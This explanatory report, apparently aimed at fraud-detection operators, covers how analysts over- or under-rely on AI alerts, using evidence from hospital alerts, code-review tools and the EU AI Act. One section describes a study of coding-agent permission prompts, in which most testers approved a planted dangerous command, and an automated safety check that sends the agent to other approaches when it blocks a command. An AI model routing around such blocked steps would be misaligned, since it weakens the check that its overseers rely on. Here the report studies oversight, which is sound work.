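The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The task was not fraud review, but some review screens also make disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing. If an analyst can confirm an alert with one click but has to write a reason for dismissing it, the data will contain too many confirmed alerts. Requiring the same amount of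 work for both removes that incentive.

The operator should also record where each label came from. A bank's confirmation that a card was stolen is stronger evidence than an analyst's verdict, and a verdict given without seeing the score is more independent than one given after. The operator can give the more independent labels greater weight in training and test the new model only on those labels. Some of them will come from the random reviews described above.

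### Whether analysts lose their skills

Analysts who always work with a system may become worse at judging cases without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without it afterwards.

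The 6-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could account for part of the difference. The doctors had also used the system for only about three months. They may have paid less attention when it was off rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma, and inattention is probably easier to reverse. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence for skill loss as nascent and note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

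The studies covered here report no comparable result for fraud analysts, but an operator can watch for the problem with little extra work, because reviews with the verdict hidden already measure how well analysts perform without the system. If their performance on cases of similar difficulty declined over several months, that would be a reason to give them more regular practice without the system. The decline would matter most during an outage, or when criminals adopt a method that the model has not learned to detect.

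### What the EU AI Act requires

European law treats over-reliance as a risk that providers of some AI systems must address. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables them to stay aware of possible automation bias.

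Awareness is a weak standard because a provider might claim to meet it with a warning in the user manual, even if analysts accept most of the system's mistakes. Results from planted errors would be far better evidence of effective oversight than a warning, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on providers, because over-reliance also depends on a system's design and on where people use it. It also discusses how hard the awareness duty will be to enforce.

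The Act's rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Most fraud alerts will probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat the Act's rule that systems for assessing creditworthiness are high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud.

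According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the exception applies only to systems whose main intended use is detecting fraud, and it does not cover systems for detecting money laundering. Those systems would be high-risk only if they fell under one of the uses listed in the Act. It is less clear whether the exception covers a system that looks for money mules, because mules are part of both fraud and money laundering.

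Testing the analysts could bring a fraud team under a different part of the Act. The Commission's draft treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, including those that rate the quality of their work. A spreadsheet that counts how many planted frauds each analyst caught is unlikely to qualify as AI. But if an employer used an AI system to turn those results into performance ratings, the high-risk rules could apply to that system, even if the fraud model were exempt.

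## Changing alerts and review so that analysts use them well

An operator can use decision logs and planted errors to find what analysts are getting wrong, but the same behavior can have several causes. Analysts who dismiss most alerts may be tired of false ones, short of time, or right to dismiss them. An operator who chooses a remedy before finding the cause can make the problem worse, for example by adding explanations that analysts don't have time to read.

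### Matching each problem to a first change

| Problem | Likely cause | How to check | First change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts ignore alerts | Too many are false, or serious ones look like the rest | Measure each rule's precision and find out how many dismissed alerts were correct | Remove or downgrade the weakest rules |
| Analysts accept the system's errors | Checking takes too long, or the verdict shapes how they read the evidence | Plant errors, with the verdict shown to some analysts and hidden from others | Link each claim to the record behind it |
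| Review is slow | One event raises several alerts, or the data is spread over several screens | Watch a few reviews and count the repeats | Merge repeats and put the data on one screen |
| Analysts disagree with each other | They apply different standards or know different facts | Give two analysts the same cases separately | Write down the criteria, with examples |

A high dismissal rate is not a problem in itself. In the running example, 83% of alerts are false, so analysts who dismiss 83% of them may be dismissing exactly the false ones, or they may be dismissing some real ones.

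### Hospital drug alerts

Hospitals have studied this question for years, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drug interactions. A doctor overrides an alert by continuing with the prescription anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Experts who examined the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. The override rate alone is therefore weak evidence about whether doctors are making mistakes.

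A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). If the doctors who gave these reasons did what they said, only about 37% of all the alerts were ignored. Some may have just clicked the handiest reason, and an operator could find out by checking whether the monitoring took place.

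*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined a system whose designers had screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors in primary care accepted 40% of its 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. If accepted alerts were all correct and these overrides were typical, about 59% of all alerts were correct, and prescribers overrode roughly a third of those. The true share overridden may be lower because the sample came from the heaviest overriders. The inappropriate overrides still exposed patients to serious risks, including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

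Grading alerts by severity can make doctors more likely to accept them. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals, one that graded its alerts and one that showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with grades and 34% at the other. For moderately severe alerts, the figures were 29% and 10%. The 100% figure is weaker evidence for grading because the software at the first hospital did not let doctors go ahead with the most dangerous combinations. The difference for moderate alerts is better evidence that grading affects attention, although the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

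A fraud team could copy this arrangement by holding a payment only when the evidence is strong, and listing weaker signals on the customer's page without interrupting anyone. Blocking every payment in the top grade makes sense only if almost all of them are fraudulent. In the running example, only 52% of even the 500 highest-scoring payments are fraudulent.

### Sepsis alerts with low precision

Some alerts are useful even when most are false. Hospitals use software to detect early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model, widely used in US hospitals, on 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

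That study measured the model's accuracy and did not test whether alerts helped patients, but a later trial did. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the trial's design, in which 45 wards switched from masked to active alerts in a random order. The software recorded masked alerts without showing them to anyone, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Active alerts went to the nurses and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge them.

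In a trial of about 60,000 patients, published in 2024, Arabi and colleagues found that the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with active alerts. The alert used a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state, so the result is not evidence for the model that Wong and colleagues tested. But it does show that an imperfect alert can save lives when staff have to respond and the first response is a quick assessment. A false alert that takes five minutes of a nurse's time does far less harm than one that freezes a customer's account.

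Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients in English hospital groups, called Trusts. Before adjustment, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower at every Trust after the new system arrived. After the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the reduction was significant at two of the three Trusts that had introduced sepsis screening tools. A fraud team that compares losses before and after a redesign faces the same problem, because fraud may have been falling already.

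### Google's limit on false warnings

Google limits false alerts from its static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a check that shows warnings during code review must produce less than 10% "effective false positives", which are warnings that the developer saw but took no positive action on. A correct warning therefore counts as false if the developer didn't understand it, while a mistaken one that led to a welcome improvement does not. Checks that stop code from compiling must produce no effective false positives.

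The limit followed years of failure. In 2006 Google began running a bug finder every night and listing the results on a dashboard, which few engineers used because it was outside their normal work. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix.

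Google now shows warnings in the tool where engineers review each other's code. A reviewer can click "Please fix", and anyone involved can click "Not useful", which sends a report to the people who maintain the check. If a check's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, Google switches it off until its owners have improved it. In 2018 there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day, a ratio of just under 5%. Google also puts its overall rate of effective false positives at just below 5%. But clicks can understate that rate, because a developer who ignores a warning may not click anything.

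Sometimes rewording an alert is enough. One code check warned that a function had received too many arguments. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was wrong, but it was right every time. The developers had used a type of placeholder that the function did not accept, and the complaints stopped once the message included this explanation.

A 10% limit would be far too strict for most fraud systems. Leaving a style problem in code does little harm, but missing a fraud in the running example costs $200, so reviewing an alert can be worthwhile even when 97% of similar alerts are false. Fraud teams can still copy the procedure. Each rule needs an owner, analysts need an easy way to report bad alerts, and the team needs to agree on when the owner must fix or withdraw a rule.

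### Filtering and merging AI code reviews

Developers of AI code review systems have also had to deal with false alerts. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which one language model looks for faults and another discards comments that seem wrong. On test cases with 767 known faults, the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% but lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%.

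These figures imply that the filter removed about 103 wrong comments and 44 correct ones, if each correct comment matched one fault, so about 30% of the discarded comments were correct. ByteDance accepted that loss because developers had begun to ignore all comments when there were too many. Under the 2.5% cut-off in the running example, discarding alerts when 30% of them are correct would be a serious mistake unless the shorter queue made analysts much better at judging the rest.

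ByteDance also withdraws accurate rules if developers don't act on them, such as some warnings about unexplained numbers in code. When several comments are similar, the system keeps one at random. That would be dangerous in a fraud queue, because the discarded alerts might concern other payments by the same thief. If a fraud system merges similar alerts, the merged alert should list every payment it covers.

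The code-hosting company GitHub takes a similar approach with its AI reviewer, Copilot. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of reviews and groups repeated comments about the same error. GitHub also adopted a model that raised positive feedback by 6% although it made reviews 16% slower. Positive feedback measures what developers like, so it may miss errors they don't notice.

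Developers seem to act more often on specific comments than on general ones. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 AI review tools on GitHub, four of which had enough suitable comments to judge whether developers acted on them. Developers acted on 6.5% to 19.2% of comments from tools that pointed to particular lines and 0.9% to 4.2% from tools that reviewed a whole file at once, compared with 60% of comments from human reviewers. The tools used language models that are now old, so the gap between them and human reviewers may have narrowed. Developers also acted more often on short comments and those containing code, but the study was observational and cannot establish that either feature caused the response.

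The AI may also lack facts that the team takes for granted. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers blamed incorrect comments on missing knowledge about the project, and 55% had given the AI instructions specific to their team or code. A fraud team could similarly give its system a list of known exceptions, such as a company that pays hundreds of new suppliers every January.

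### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents ask for permission before they run commands on a user's computer, and frequent requests can turn approval into a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most individual commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

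A test with a planted error gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

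The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The 89% measures recall, and the company does not report how often the check blocks safe commands. But the low refusal rate is hard to dismiss, because the planted commands were meant to be obvious.

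With the new default, the agent runs commands that the check classifies as safe and tries another approach when the check blocks one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. A fraud system could use a similar limit to send cases to an analyst after a sudden run of automatic refusals.

### Making checks easier and asking for a decision first

Changes to the alerts reduce the errors that reach analysts, and changes to the review process help analysts catch the rest. Making alerts easier to cross-check is usually the best first change. In the laboratory, people kept checking even very unreliable alerts when a check was quick and conclusive. Wiczorek and Meyer deducted two points for a second look and ten for a wrong answer, and the rate of second looks did not fall over 160 images. Linking each alert to the right record takes some engineering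 work once and a few seconds per alert afterwards. The link helps little if the record would look the same for a fraudulent payment and a legitimate one.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept a verdict. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people whose task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, and they helped most among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

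*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that participants often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Irritated analysts may enter a token first answer just to see the verdict, which would defeat the purpose of the extra step. If a first decision takes one minute, requiring it for all 2,390 alerts in the running example would add about 40 hours of work a day.

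Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The paper also describes an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and even fewer when they saw the complete solution. Giving people something they can check may therefore be more effective than making them work harder.

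Having analysts make a first decision before seeing the tool's verdict also doesn't help if they lack the knowledge to decide well. It works best when analysts do well on their own but change their minds after seeing a wrong verdict. Operators can identify these cases by planting errors in the verdicts.

### Second opinions

A second opinion can expose an error that the first reviewer and the system share, if the second reviewer judges the case independently. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance. But in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu and colleagues found that always showing a second opinion beside the AI's advice reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When people could choose whether to ask for one, over-reliance sometimes fell without under-reliance rising.

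Reviewing every alert twice would double the analysts' work, but having a second analyst review 100 difficult cases a day, at five minutes each, would take just over eight hours. The second analyst should not see the first one's decision or the system's verdict. If each analyst misses 15% of frauds and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 2%, but that share could be much closer to 15% if both read the same misleading summary. A second AI model trained on the same data as the first has the same weakness.

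Double reviews also show where analysts apply different standards. In the hospital studies, experts who judged whether overrides were appropriate agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A fraud team with a much lower score should compare the cases on which analysts differ and write a rule for them, such as when a new address alone justifies calling the customer.

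### Feedback, training and control

Analysts can learn when to trust a system only if they find out when it was wrong. There is promising evidence that feedback makes people and AI more accurate together, but it comes from comparisons between different experiments. Reviewing ten closed cases a week, at five minutes each, would take an analyst 50 minutes. The cases need to include approved payments as well as declined ones. Feedback can mislead when outcomes are missing, as they often are for declined payments.

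Analysts can also tell the system's owners what went wrong. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting developers give a reason when they close one of Copilot's comments. A fraud screen could offer reasons such as "customer has moved" or "same event as an earlier alert", each of which suggests a different fix.

Teaching analysts the system's typical errors is quicker than waiting for them to discover those errors themselves. Cabrera and colleagues tested this kind of training in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They gave 225 people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of fake reviews, satellite images or bird photographs. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them spot the AI's failures and encouraging them to follow it where it was strong. For fraud analysts, a useful description might be "Most alerts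 about customers who have just moved house are false, unless someone also reset the password." Retraining the model can make such descriptions out of date, so someone has to check them after every update.

Letting analysts adjust the system's output is meant to make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast students' test scores with the help of an imperfect model. People were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. Fraud analysts could similarly adjust a score within a fixed range, which would add a few seconds to each case.

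Letting analysts adjust a score helps when they reject a system that is better than they are. It does not help when they already rely on the system too much, and their adjustments can make a good score worse. Letting them choose which alerts appear is riskier. Google once let developers hide warnings from particular checks. When it removed the settings, it received many complaints, which revealed faults that the settings had hidden, including a C++ check that also ran on files in another language. Google now allows some customisation for a whole project but not for individual developers. A fraud team should likewise change a noisy rule for everyone instead of letting each analyst mute it.

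### Closing low-risk cases without review

Closing an alert automatically saves the whole cost of reviewing it. In the running example, the lowest-ranked 1,390 alerts cost $6,950 a day to review and include 65 frauds worth $13,000. Reviewing them saves money only if analysts catch more than about 53% of those frauds. If they catch half, closing the alerts would save the company $450 a day.

That calculation treats the analysts' performance as fixed. They may be missing half the frauds because the queue is too long or the evidence is hard to find, and fixing either problem often costs less than accepting the missed frauds. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly labelled harmless. A system that closed those emails automatically would have missed all of them.

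Human review added far less in Anthropic's test, where the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Removing reviewers does little harm when they catch almost nothing that the software misses, but an operator needs a test like this one to know whether that is true.

The frauds missed through automatic closure are likely to be new kinds, which may get low scores because they do not resemble past cases. The operator should therefore include automatically closed cases in the random reviews described earlier.

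### When use rises but decisions don't improve

A redesign can make a system more popular without improving decisions. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) separates developers who interact with AI reviews from those who only receive them. In its example, the AI reviews every repository, but only 60% of users engage with the reviews. Engagement is a better measure than coverage, but neither shows whether the code has fewer faults.

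In the developer survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for code review, but its use was associated with slightly more difficulty handling the volume of reviews. Developers with the most reviews may be more likely to use AI, so the survey does not show that AI added to their work. It also gives no evidence that adopting AI had solved the problem.

Counting resolved comments has similar limits. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on GitHub. Developers had marked between 54.8% and 72.9% of them as resolved, depending on the tool. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of these, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In 67 the comment was wrong, and in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose.

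A review comment can be marked as resolved while the fault remains in the code. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. Reformatting the code changes the line the comment refers to, so software may treat the comment as outdated although the fault is still there. In tests on artificial programs, a measure based on changed lines wrongly counted a fault as resolved in 72.9% of the versions that still contained it. These programs were built to test such mistakes, so the rate in real projects could be very different. ByteDance uses a similar measure to monitor its reviewer, and its researchers acknowledge that a changed line does not prove the comment caused the change.

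If a fraud team's analysts close 30% more alerts a day after a redesign, their decisions may not have improved. To find out, the operator has to compare the analysts' errors before and after the redesign.

### Applying the steps to the payment queue

Suppose planted cases show that analysts in the running example catch 90% of the frauds among the 1,000 highest-scoring payments but only half of those in the lowest-scoring group. Wrongly dismissed alerts are therefore a problem mainly in that group. In the logs, one rule accounts for 300 of the group's 1,390 alerts, but those 300 include only three of its 65 frauds. Another 300 alerts are repeats, raised within an hour of an earlier alert on the same card.

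The rule's precision is 1%, below the 2.5% cut-off, so the operator should remove it. Removing it saves $1,500 a day in reviews and lets through at most $600 in fraud. Merging the repeats saves up to another $1,500, though a merged case takes a little longer to review than a single payment.

| Lowest group, per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 1,390 | 790 |
| Frauds in those cases | 65 | 62 |
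| Cost of review | $6,950 | $3,950 |
| Fraud stopped if analysts catch half | $6,500 | $6,200 |
| Net saving | −$450 | $2,250 |

Closing the whole group without review would have looked sensible before these changes, but afterwards the group is worth reviewing even if analysts get no better at it. The full queue falls from 2,390 cases to 1,790, which saves up to 50 hours a day.

The operator can then work on the missed frauds. If analysts skip the login history because it takes two minutes to find, each alert should link to it. Half the analysts, chosen at random, could get the link for eight weeks while the others keep the old screen. If analysts with the link catch 80% of the frauds in the lowest group instead of 50%, the link will help stop about 19 more frauds a day, worth roughly $3,700. The operator should check that these analysts don't decline more legitimate payments.

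Having analysts decide first may be worth a separate trial on the 500 payments ranked from 501 to 1,000, if analysts there follow planted wrong verdicts that they would otherwise reject. One extra minute for each payment costs $500 a day. If a missed fraud costs $200 and a needless decline costs $20, the change has to prevent three missed frauds or 25 needless declines a day to cover that cost.

Analysts should continue to review about 30 of the 300 payments a day that the removed rule would have flagged, without knowing why those payments are in the queue. If 1% of the payments are fraudulent, analysts would find about nine frauds in a month of 900 reviews. If they find more than about 22, the fraud rate has probably passed the 2.5% cut-off, and the operator should consider restoring the rule.
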